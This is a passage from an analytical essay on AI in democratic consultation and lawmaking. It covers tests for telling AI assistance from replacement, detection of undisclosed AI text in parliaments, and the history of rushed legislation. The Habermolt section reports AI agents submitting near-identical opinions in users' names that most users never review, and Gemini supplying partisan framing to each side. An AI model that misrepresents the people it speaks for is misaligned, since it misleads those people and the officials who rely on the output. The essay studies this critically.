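People were most reluctant to have AI summarise, structure arguments and combine opinions, which are among the tasks organisers most want it to do. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones, although LLMs are known to invent facts. This comparison of tasks was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that telling people the software is accurate may not be enough to reassure them.

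The result seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people often preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. But those participants had used the system, while the Germans only read about it. People deciding whether to accept an invitation usually haven't used the system either. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think attitudes could improve if AI makes people better off, or worsen if it takes people's jobs. If AI becomes ordinary, attitudes to it may no longer have much effect on who takes part.

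### Incentives and capacity

All these cases depend on officials or legislators who want to use what the public tells them. The political scientist Daniel Berliner argues in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy* that many don't. He thinks the deeper cause of unresponsive government is that the distribution of power gives politicians no incentive to do what people want, though they do sometimes misjudge what that is. Berliner is responding to theorists such as Hélène Landemore, who hopes that AI will make democracy more inclusive and deliberative. He warns that a large public exercise can make matters worse by giving an unresponsive government "a veneer of legitimacy".

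His argument implies that faster tools will help only when someone in power wants the answer. Suppose software cuts a consultation on the accident bill from six months to two weeks. If the committee can't decide what counts as a serious accident, it may well use the result. But if the governing party has promised AI companies that they won't have to pay compensation, it will ignore the result however quickly it arrives, and can then claim to have consulted 10,000 people.

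Berliner still sees a use for AI, because agencies and city governments often do want to learn about new problems or hear new ideas, and AI can help them process what people send. How much it helps depends on what they want to learn. Software can count complaints about the two-day deadline well, but understanding why a nurse was afraid to report an accident takes human attention and knowledge of hospitals.

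Weinberg puts more emphasis on capacity, arguing that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but public institutions lack the staff to choose and check them, contracts that let them audit a supplier's system, and common standards. Tools that summarise the public's views have no certification comparable to the international norms for monitoring voting technology. Weinberg works with Carnegie California, which helped to develop Engaged California, so this account of what such programmes need comes from a supporter.

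On this account, faster tools make the problem worse. Weinberg imagines an institution that uses AI to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours to meet a deadline. It gets a tidy report but skips the careful review that helps people understand one another. The strain would grow with the number of consultations. A committee with 100 staff hours a month for checking can give all 100 to a single consultation, but only ten hours each to ten consultations. It could then make mistakes even if every member wanted to follow the public's advice.

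Weinberg's practical remedies include having organisers show participants how the software classified their comments and letting participants correct the summary before legislators see it. Independent testers would also check that a tool preserves rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do, and a tool that failed would be barred from public use. Each of these steps adds some days to the process, and they require paid staff. The Californian law shows how easily legislators can overlook that expense. According to the Assembly's analysis, helping with deliberations could plausibly cost other state agencies more than $150,000 a year in total, and the bill gives them no money for it.

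The two arguments are compatible, and Weinberg accepts that the obstacles are political as well as bureaucratic, but they differ on what to fix first. If Berliner is right, a well-staffed legislature with excellent tools will still ignore recommendations that hurt powerful interests. If capacity is the main constraint, new staff and standards should lead to more action even on difficult subjects. The annual reports under California's new law, which must record which recommendations the state carried out, could help test these explanations. If well-staffed agencies adopted the cheap, popular recommendations and let the contested ones lapse, that would suggest Berliner is right.

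So far, the cases fit Berliner's argument somewhat better. Taiwan acted on fraud, where the parties largely agreed, and Team Mirai avoids divisive questions by design. People who build these tools seem to share his doubts. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 57 participants at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy, and that the statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. Their pessimism is more convincing because builders have reason to be optimistic about their own tools.

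A legislature's incentive to listen to the public can change. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city council commissioned a citizens' assembly after years of conflict over a piece of land. AI helped to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses from residents, and the assembly agreed on 22 recommendations. Sarabi, who helps to design Engaged California, reports that these are now shaping the site's future. The council had a reason to listen because it had failed to settle the matter itself. A legislature that is deadlocked on a bill is in a similar position. A legislature that isn't deadlocked could create a weaker incentive by promising, before the public process begins, to answer or vote on the result by a fixed date. Ignoring the result would then do members some political harm.

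## Telling assistance from replacement

A committee that has promised to answer a citizens' assembly by a fixed date could have an LLM draft the answers in an afternoon. If the members read the drafts, change some and can defend the rest, the LLM has sped up their work. If they sign whatever it produces, they have in effect delegated to it the choice of which recommendations to accept. The published answers could be identical in both cases, so outsiders need some other way to tell which happened.

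### Four tests

The tests below apply to whoever answers for a decision, such as the minister who signs an order or the member who leads on a bill.

| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can the responsible person state the reasons without the tool? | Answers to unscripted questions | People can memorise reasons that the tool supplied |
| Did anyone have a real chance to reject the output? | The time, staff and authority available before the deadline | A formal right to reject may be unusable in practice |
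| Did anyone reject or change any of it? | Earlier drafts and a log of changes | A good tool may need few changes |
| Did the users disclose the tool? | A note naming the tool and its task | An honest label doesn't show who decided |

Suppose an LLM recommends keeping the two-day deadline in the AI accident bill because the regulator has to warn other companies quickly. The bill's sponsor can easily repeat that reason, so an opponent should ask her why she wants two days and not four, and what evidence would change her mind. Many members would fail this test on most bills because they vote with their party. Applying it to everyone would condemn ordinary party voting too, so it makes more sense to apply it only to the members who lead on the bill.

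The second test is partly arithmetic. A committee with one hour to review 240 recommendations has 15 seconds for each, which is barely enough time to read it.

The third test needs an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 200 recommendations contain no errors is less than one in 20,000, so a committee that accepted all 200 almost certainly accepted some bad ones.

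Disclosure matters mainly because outsiders can't ask the other three questions without it. Porto Alegre's councillors, for example, had no reason to ask about AI because they did not know ChatGPT had drafted their bill.

### Krell's constitutional amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would turn this distinction into law. According to NPR, it would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and would invalidate any law made in breach of the ban. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval. Krell chose this route partly because she wants voters to discuss what AI should do.

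Krell did not explain how to tell whether AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and who it applies to.

If California passed the accident bill with Krell's amendment in force, a company facing a fine would have a strong reason to argue that AI made the law. Its lawyers might obtain a chatbot's draft containing the two-day deadline, and the sponsor might reply that she considered the deadline and agreed with it. The draft would show where the deadline came from but not whether she considered it, and up to 119 other legislators would also have voted. To settle the matter, a judge would have to question legislators about their thinking, which American courts generally avoid.

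The ban's effect would then depend largely on who has the burden of proof. If courts presumed that a vote expresses human judgement, the ban would almost never apply. If legislators had to prove that they thought for themselves, every law drafted with AI would be open to legal challenge, and members would have a reason to delete their chats with the AI.

A more workable rule would depend on something a clerk can record. For example, it could require the sponsor to disclose any use of AI and answer questions about the bill at a public hearing before the vote. A court could easily check whether the hearing took place, though the hearing wouldn't prove that anyone had thought hard. Krell's broader wording would still be useful in clear cases, such as a proposal to let software cast a member's vote.

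### The South Korean president and Gemini

On 21 October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The day before, the head of a new investigative agency had attended a Cabinet meeting, and the opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his government. Gemini's answer was that excluding the agency's head from Cabinet meetings would contradict the law that places the agency under the president (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

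Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that supported them. One told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

Gemini almost certainly did not make Lee's decision. 박 (2026) reports in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* that Lee had called for such attendance since January, and that his office pointed out he had given his reasons publicly at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October. He could state his reasons without the tool, was free to ignore its answer, and disclosed that he had used it.

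It was still a poor use of AI. Lee's office said he had only checked legal facts, but the answer he posted also called the opposition's argument "sophistry". *국정현안 'AI답변' 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) reports criticism that he should have relied on an official legal review. A government lawyer who writes such a review can face questions about it and has a reputation to lose. The text of a law also can't settle whether the agency head's presence would weaken public confidence in investigations. Since each side got the answer it wanted, neither answer was much evidence. A leader who cites a chatbot should at least publish the exact question and the answer it gives when the same question is worded from the other side.

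Lee drew political criticism for his openness, and one opposition lawmaker asked why the country should not simply replace him with Gemini. President Trump has also acknowledged using AI but, when asked how, replied, "I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Other politicians could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

### Undisclosed AI text in parliaments

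Many do seem to keep quiet about using AI. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI writing in British written ministerial statements and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. Officials usually draft the British statements, so those results reflect government departments more than ordinary members.

The researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from before 2021, had an LLM summarise them, and had LLMs write new texts from the summaries, much as a politician might start from notes. They then trained a classifier on paragraphs from the originals and the imitations. The classifier gives each word and pair of adjacent words a weight, adds up the weights, and labels the text as AI-written if the total is at least zero. Anyone can therefore see which words led to the label, which is useful because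 people do little better than chance at spotting AI writing unaided.

The classifier then checked 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts from 2021 onwards.

| Texts labelled as AI-written | 2021 (UK) or 2021–22 (Sweden) | 2026 to April (UK) or 2025–26 (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, judging the whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, judging the whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
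| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The first column shows the false positive rate, because ChatGPT did not exist yet. It makes a rough correction possible:

estimated share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

For British texts in 2026, this gives (0.155 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or about 13%. The formula assumes that the classifier misses nothing, so the true share could be higher. The false positive rate may also change over time. The classifier flagged 3.5% of British texts from 2022, although ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Using 3.5% as the false positive rate lowers the estimate to about 12%, which is still a large increase.

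The classifier is much less reliable as evidence against one person. In 2023 it flagged 4.4% of the British texts, and if its error rate was the same as in 2021, about half of those were flagged wrongly. When Suvanto and colleagues tested it on single paragraphs, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written British paragraphs and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. They later ignored paragraphs that it classified with low confidence.

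Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "chatbot" and "Claude" and found no disclosures of AI use. In the last Swedish session, about 300 motions contained AI-assisted passages, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. The IPU recommends labelling such documents with the tool and version, but its guidelines aren't binding. Members also have a reason not to follow them, since nearly half of British respondents in a survey that Suvanto and colleagues cite did not support members using AI assistants.

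#### The figures for speeches

AI seems to be common in speeches too. The Economist's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), the Croatian edition of an analysis from September, reports that about one word in ten in British parliamentary debates was composed with AI's help. In the same analysis, a commercial detector called Pangram flagged up to 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The analysis covered only contributions of more than 100 words, so the share of everything members say could be different.

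Pangram's maker puts its false positive rate at 0.01%, according to Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 human-written speeches would produce one false alarm, far too few to explain the Canadian result. But this is the company's own figure, and a detector can do worse on unusual kinds of text. Dale Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, writes that the 20% figure seems high at first, partly because Canadian members recite so many stock phrases. *how does congressmember use ai*, a post about the US Congress, drops detectors because of false positives and instead counts words that AI overuses. That method can't prove AI use either, since people may pick up the same words from what they read. The best check would be to run Pangram on speeches from before ChatGPT, where it should flag almost none.

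#### Wording and judgement

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only whether AI produced the wording, not whether it made the judgement. It would flag a member who worked out five arguments and had a chatbot polish them, but miss one who asked a chatbot how to vote and explained the answer in her own words. Detectors are therefore useful mainly for the disclosure test.

Occasionally a speech reveals more about how AI was used. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, read out an AI's line, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", in the middle of a speech, according to Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*. He had evidently not read the text carefully beforehand, so he had hardly used his chance to reject it. But legislators have long read out other people's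 words. Smith complains that Canadian members recite lines from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants, and would ban prepared speeches altogether.

Other uses are plainly assistance. Scott Reid, a Conservative member, told The Canadian Press that during question period he had asked an AI which rule a heckler was breaking so he could report it to the clerk. The clerk knows the rules and could correct a wrong answer immediately.

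Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* provides some evidence on whether AI changes decisions as well as wording. Decker ran the US Congressional Record and all bills since January 2023 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. AI use was widespread, but members who used it proposed similar bills and were no more productive than before, which counts against the idea that AI has taken over policy in Congress. However, the AI-written speeches were considerably more socially progressive than the members' ideology would predict. The model may have changed what members said on the record, or the staff who use AI may be more progressive. Decker also found that AI use spread largely as staff moved between offices, so some members may not know they have anything to disclose.

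Outsiders have few ways to tell whether AI has assisted deliberation or replaced it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* focuses on government officials because transparency and freedom of information rules often give better access to their records than to those of politicians outside government.

### Habermolt

In the cases so far, a politician uses AI but still casts the vote. Habermolt, a public website, goes further by letting an AI agent take part in a deliberation on a citizen's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues built and tested the site, and they describe the work in *HABERMOLT* (2026).

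The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for everyone to agree on, and ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, the voting rule the Habermas Machine also uses. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the agents next update, so the winner can change at any time. The agents don't talk to one another directly.

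Users can read, edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Once a week, the site emails them the recent action that an LLM rates most likely to misrepresent them, so they can review it. They can also ask the agent to interview them about a topic before it contributes.

#### The case for delegation

Low and colleagues argue that human attention is now the main limit on public deliberation. The Habermas Machine can draft a statement in seconds, but its participants still need about 15 minutes per question. Someone who wanted a say on 200 questions a year would need 50 hours. An agent could cover all 200 after a few interviews, and would give a nurse on night shifts as much of a presence as a retired lawyer. Its user can also correct it at any time, whereas voters usually wait years to replace a legislator.

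#### What the tests found

By the time of the study, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 meaning the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

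People who choose an interview may hold more varied views to begin with, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. But opinions from agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents may well have been giving the models' usual view of a topic instead of their users' views. A more direct test would be to have users write their own opinions first and then compare them with the agents' opinions.

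The winning statements were also vague. Two LLM judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When Low and colleagues told a single LLM to read the opinions and write something specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed so widely about whether those statements represented the agents that their judgments on this are weak evidence. One preferred the statements to a plain LLM summary in 26% of clear comparisons and the other in 87%.

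Users can correct the agent, which is supposed to keep them in charge, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, though the similarity of the opinions makes it more likely that many never looked. Habermolt treats silence as consent, whereas Team Mirai's chatbot submits nothing until the citizen confirms it. Correcting the agent's notes changes only its future opinions, so a user who discovers an error has to find and fix each old opinion separately, which takes longer the more opinions the agent has given.

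Of the four tests, Habermolt does well on disclosure, since everyone knows that agents wrote the opinions. Users have a formal chance to reject these opinions, but few do. The site also doesn't require users to know about most of the deliberations their agent joins, and they can't give reasons for positions they don't know they have taken.

### Whether software should deliberate for citizens

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali would object even if the agents made no mistakes. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), they argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not just for the decisions they produce, so automating them destroys some of democracy's value. Suppose Ana's agent correctly predicts that she would vote to publish accident reports at once. The result is the same as if she had taken part, but she has not heard Dina's worry about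 hospitals or had to answer it.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair, transparent procedures to settle their conflicts, and that LLMs could displace those procedures. If Dina loses a vote, she can see how many people opposed her, but she has much less reason to accept a loss that depends on how a model interpreted a thousand interviews. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep LLMs well away from formal democratic decisions. They are more hopeful about wider public debate, where LLMs could help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

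The strongest reply, which follows from the point about attention, is that most citizens never deliberate about most bills, so an agent would usually speak for someone who would otherwise have said nothing. On this view, Lazar and Manuali compare the agent with an ideal citizen who has time for everything, when the real alternative is a consultation dominated by organised interests. Ana would lose nothing by sending an agent to a discussion she would never have joined.

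This reply is fairly convincing when the result is only advice and the agents say what their users would say. The Habermolt results cast doubt on the second condition. If 54 agents mostly repeat one model's view, the committee hears that view 54 times and may take it for public opinion, which could be worse than hearing nothing. The reply also depends on agents not replacing people who would otherwise have come in person. Organisers could test this by offering agents in some districts and not in others, and comparing how many residents take part themselves.

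For binding decisions, Lazar and Manuali have the better argument. An elected member also acts for absent citizens, but she can change her mind during a debate, has to explain her vote, and can lose her seat. It would be safer for an agent to alert Dina to a question about hospital reports and interview her for ten minutes before submitting anything. Fewer people would take part than with full delegation, but those who did would have thought about the question.

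### Loss of skill

All of this requires people who can judge what the software produces. Calo warns that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese, the law professor who thinks AI could reduce errors in lawmaking, also told NPR that members might stop probing and questioning if they relied on it too much. Since most members already leave drafting to others, losing that skill may matter more among staff. Junior clerks learn how bills work by summarising hearings and comparing amendments, which are among the first tasks that parliaments hand to AI.

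These warnings are predictions, and the better measurements come from other fields. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

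*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. Compared with students without a chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on maths practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

Drafting a law differs from both tasks, partly because several people check each draft. Still, the Turkish result suggests that a junior drafter would learn more from a tool that asked "Who counts as a company?" than from one that supplied the definition. A parliament could also have each junior clerk summarise one hearing every month before seeing the AI's summary. Comparing the two would reveal omissions in both, and after a year or two the parliament would know whether its clerks' unaided work was getting worse.

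## What is lost when deliberation is shortened

Suppose a parliament with skilled clerks, careful checks and good tools passes the AI accident bill in three weeks instead of 300 days. Its members still take every step and answer for the result, so they have not bypassed anything. But they may have lost something, because not everything that happens in those 300 days is work. People calm down, hear about the bill from a colleague, notice a mistake while thinking about something else, or get used to the idea of losing.

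### What delay does

James Madison gave the classic defence of delay in *The Federalist*, a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution. He warned that a people swayed by passion, or misled by self-interested men, may demand measures that they will later be the first to condemn. He wanted a senate with long terms to hold such measures back until "the cool and deliberate sense of the community" returned.

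The British Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law in two days in September 1998, while emotions were high after a bombing in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Its main provision made it easier for courts to convict people of belonging to a banned organisation on the word of a senior police officer. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the main British inquiry into hurried laws, cites the law professor Brice Dickson as saying a decade later that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used the provision.

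Laboratory experiments give Madison some support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that fewer than 20% of players accepted low offers straight away, but 60% to 80% did so after waiting about ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz later tried a 24-hour wait and found fewer rejections only when people played for lottery tickets with large prizes, not for ordinary cash. The low offers were unfair, so delay can reduce justified anger as well as rashness. AI can do little to make anger fade faster. It could remind angry members how earlier laws passed in anger turned out, but this would help only if they were already calm enough to listen.

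Delay also gives people time to find out about a bill that affects them. In May 2025 New Zealand's government changed the law on pay equity claims under urgency, a procedure that removes the waiting time between a bill's stages. 1News' *Urgency under scrutiny as pay equity changes rushed through* (2025) quotes the opposition leader, Chris Hipkins, complaining that no New Zealander had known about the plan until a few hours earlier. He said it would extinguish claims affecting tens if not hundreds of thousands of people. AI could probably help more with this than with any other function of delay. Software could work out which occupations a bill affects and send the workers, such as care workers, a plain summary within the hour. But the government has to publish the text first, and a government that wants to surprise people won't publish it early. The workers also need a free evening to read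 the summary and decide what they think.

Opponents then need time to organise. The Clerk of the House of Commons told the Lords committee that in the most extreme cases, the ability of outsiders to comment is "in practice non-existent". JUSTICE, a British legal charity, added that a rushed bill pulls its few staff away from other bills, which then get less scrutiny too. An LLM could draft JUSTICE's briefing overnight, but a union would still need time to meet and consult its members before it could promise their support.

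Rushing a bill may only delay opposition until after it becomes law. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that weakened two anti-corruption bodies, and the president signed it the same day. According to the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Laws beyond the Rules of Procedure*, the public then opposed the authorities more openly than at any time since the full-scale war began. Parliament restored the bodies' independence nine days after passing the law.

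Some errors surface only with time, because someone with the right experience has to hear about the bill and make the connection, which may happen in the first week or the tenth. The three engineers in the invented consultation, for example, knew from their own work that published reports would help attackers. Software is less help with a problem like this, which nobody has thought to look for, than with drafting and voting mistakes. It can find undefined terms and clashing duties in minutes. In December 2025 New Zealand's parliament had to send a bill back to an earlier stage because the government had accidentally voted for an opposition amendment that created more judges than it wanted. The House was about to take 12 bills through 32 stages of debate in one week (RNZ, 2025). Software could have caught the mistaken vote at once.

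Coalitions take time to build for similar reasons. A member who wants a longer deadline for small firms has to find allies, and those allies have to ask businesses in their districts whether ten days is enough. An LLM can list likely allies in seconds, but a promise of support from a member who hasn't asked those businesses may not last until the vote.

Finally, people who lose a vote need reasons to accept the result. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who has criticised the haste of New Zealand's parliament, argues that legislators have a duty of care to the people whose lives they change, and that they must treat their opponents' disagreement as reasonable and let the opponents' representatives answer. A rushed bill may pass by the same majority, but the minority has less reason to think that anyone considered its case. RNZ's *A race to change laws sees a sprint to the courts* (2025)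 describes a growing number of unions, groups and industries taking the New Zealand government to court over fast reforms, though some would probably have sued even if the reforms had passed slowly.

AI seems least useful when people come to speak, because they want to be heard by someone who can vote. When hundreds of thousands of people wrote to a New Zealand committee about the Treaty Principles Bill, a model could have sorted the letters in a day. The committee still tried to hear most of those who wanted to speak, for about five minutes each, according to the former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer.

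### What the Lords committee found

The House of Lords Constitution Committee listed more than 30 British bills that governments had fast-tracked over about 20 years. One witness said these made up less than 5% of the total. Many concerned the Northern Ireland peace process, and others corrected errors in earlier laws, responded to court rulings or dealt with terrorism. The committee did not object to speed as such, and thought it impossible to define in advance every case where haste is acceptable.

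One of its witnesses, Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior official, said that when a bill is urgent, officials find it "nearly irresistible" to add things they have wanted for a while. The 1998 law, for instance, also made it a crime to conspire in Britain to commit offences abroad, which had nothing to do with Omagh. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament passed a law that let ministers freeze assets, and seven years later they used that power against a failed Icelandic bank.

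Temporary laws also tend to stay in force. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham, and it was due to lapse after six months. Members kept renewing it, in short debates with little evidence on how it had worked, and in 2000 they moved many of its provisions into permanent law. By then, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against its power to detain suspects for seven days.

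The most notorious case is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. After several savage dog attacks, ministers got the bill through the Commons in one sitting, on a timetable that allowed debate until four in the morning. It banned pit bull terriers, and owners then disputed in court which dogs were pit bulls. However, the House of Lords gave the bill a normal passage, so if the Act was as bad as its critics say, ordinary scrutiny in one chamber did not fix it. Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, blamed later amendments that let owners contest the destruction of their dogs.

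The committee could not establish that laws passed quickly are generally worse. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but its witness could not name a fast-tracked law, other than the Dangerous Dogs Act, that had turned out redundant or unworkable. Another witness, a law professor, conceded that the effect of scrutiny on the quality of laws is hard to prove. People also remember the notorious fast-tracked laws and forget the many that made small corrections and caused no trouble.

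### The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014

In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. British rules depended on the directive, and the government feared that companies would start deleting the records, which police used in investigations. On 10 July the home secretary, Theresa May, announced a fast-track bill, which she called "a narrow and limited response", according to Open Rights Group's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*. The *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 Explanatory Notes* (2014) give the dates.

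| July 2014 | House | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Commons | Introduction |
| 15 | Commons | Second reading, committee, report and third reading |
| 16 | Lords | Introduction and second reading |
| 17 | Lords | Committee, report and third reading, then royal assent |

MPs debated the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill on one day and peers on two. The minister proposed the timetable at 12:45 on 15 July, and it ended the debate on the bill's general principles at five o'clock, according to Hansard, the official record (*Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (Business of the House)*, 2014). In the Lords, the report stage and third reading took so little time that both start in the same column of the printed record.

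Peers widely accepted that the gap in the law was urgent, but many were angry about the procedure, according to Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2014). The government had known about the judgment since early April and did not mention a fast-track bill until July. The Constitution Committee, quoted in Morning Star's *Journalists and privacy activists decry new snooping laws*, pointed out that ministers had taken more than three months to prepare a response and were giving Parliament three sitting days.

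The bill also did more than close the gap. According to a UK Parliament summary, the committee found that clauses 3 to 7, which applied British surveillance powers to companies abroad, were unrelated to the judgment. The government replied that they only clarified existing powers. A court might have accepted that argument, but nobody had time to test it before the vote.

Some bargaining still took place during the week. To secure cross-party support, ministers agreed to a review of all investigatory powers by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who advises on such laws. The law firm Penningtons (2014) records that the Act also required more frequent reports on the interception of communications. A sunset clause ended the Act on 31 December 2016. Peers argued over whether this was too late, and one complained that he had heard no month-by-month explanation of why the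 government needed so long.

Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, then sued. On 17 July 2015, a year to the day after the Act became law, the High Court ruled that its main section broke EU law because it did not limit access to the records to serious crime or require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. The judges remarked that laws made in haste are more prone to error. The government appealed, and the Act stayed in force. On 21 December 2016, ten days before the Act expired, the EU court ruled that member states could not order the general and indiscriminate retention of such records. The Court of Appeal confirmed the two faults in January 2018, a year after the Act had expired.

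This law's replacement suggests that haste was not the only problem. The government published a draft of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, several committees examined it, and the bill then spent almost nine months in Parliament. The longer process improved it, for example by requiring judges to approve the most intrusive warrants. Yet in April 2018 the High Court found that its rules on retained data had the same two faults as the earlier law. Ministers had known about both since the 2015 ruling and had chosen to fight it. More time can reveal errors, but the government must also accept that they are errors before it will correct them.

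### Whether rushed laws need more repairs

Comparing many laws is a better test. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, collected more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK enacted between 2006 and 2012. For each law, they recorded how soon it was first amended, how many days the bill had spent in parliament, and whether officials had published an impact assessment, a study of the bill's expected costs and benefits.

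Brenner and Fazekas estimated the chance in any month that a law not yet amended would be amended. This chance was 35% lower for laws with an impact assessment than for laws without one (hazard ratio 0.65). It was about 7% higher for each doubling of the days a law spent in parliament (hazard ratio about 1.10 per unit of the natural logarithm of days), but this result was only on the edge of statistical significance and disappeared when they counted repeated amendments.

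Contested bills take longer to pass, and later governments are more likely to change them, so the figures don't show that delay makes laws worse. The figures also mostly reflect ordinary bills, so they are weak evidence about the few that parliaments pass in days. Amendment is an imperfect sign of failure too, since a parliament may never amend a useless law, such as the one passed after Omagh. Still, if parliamentary time had a large effect on the durability of laws, some trace of it should probably have appeared. Among Hungarian laws passed between 1990 and 2014 and amended within the same term, there was also no significant link between how long a law took to pass and how many changes it needed.

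The result for impact assessments fits the idea that work done before a bill reaches parliament matters more than the number of weeks the bill spends there. It doesn't prove cause and effect, because officials don't choose at random which bills to assess. There seems to be no comparable count of how often courts strike down laws passed quickly and laws passed slowly.

Rushed lawmaking is best documented in New Zealand. Its parliament has one chamber, so the main check on a bill is the select committee stage, when the public can give evidence. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, counted 88 occasions between 1987 and 2010 when a bill skipped that stage under urgency, a procedure for passing bills faster. People they interviewed gave many examples of rushed bills with faults, some of which parliament had to amend later.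 McLeay and colleagues concluded that it would take much more research to tell whether urgency usually harms the quality of laws.

Skipping the committee has become more common. According to The Spinoff's *Concern as number of laws rushed through parliament surges*, 17.4% of bills passed all their stages at once in the first 940 days of the parliament elected in 2023, up to July 2026, compared with 3.1% in the parliament elected in 2011. The government says that most of these bills concerned the Budget or its first 100 days. Palmer thinks governments of all parties have normalised urgency "by degrees", until it became a convenience. Parties seem to dislike it mainly in opposition. Chris Bishop, then in opposition, protested in 2021 that the House had 24 hours for a Covid vaccination bill. By the time of the pay equity change, he was managing the government's business in the House.

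Parliaments may rush some laws because they are short of debating time. The low figure after 2011 followed a rule change that let the House schedule extra morning sittings, so ministers no longer needed urgency to get longer hours. A parliament could therefore avoid some rushed laws by sitting more often.

### How a loss would show

Amendments and court rulings take years to appear, so a legislature that wants to know sooner whether speed has harmed its deliberation has to measure the deliberation itself. Political scientists have two main tools for this.

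The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, scores speeches. Trained coders use several scales to rate each passage in which a speaker demands something.

| What coders rate | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others cut the speaker off | The speaker can finish |
| Justification | "Two days is too short", with no reason | Several complete reasons |
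| Content | Only the speaker's own group benefits | The reasons appeal to the common good |
| Respect | The speaker ignores or insults opponents | The speaker values their arguments |
| Constructive politics | The speaker repeats a fixed position | The speaker proposes a compromise |

A parliament could check whether speeding up a bill weakens deliberation by comparing its debates with those on a similar bill that moved at normal speed. The bills need to be similar because the subject strongly affects scores for debate quality. A fall in replies to counterarguments or in proposed compromises would be a warning.

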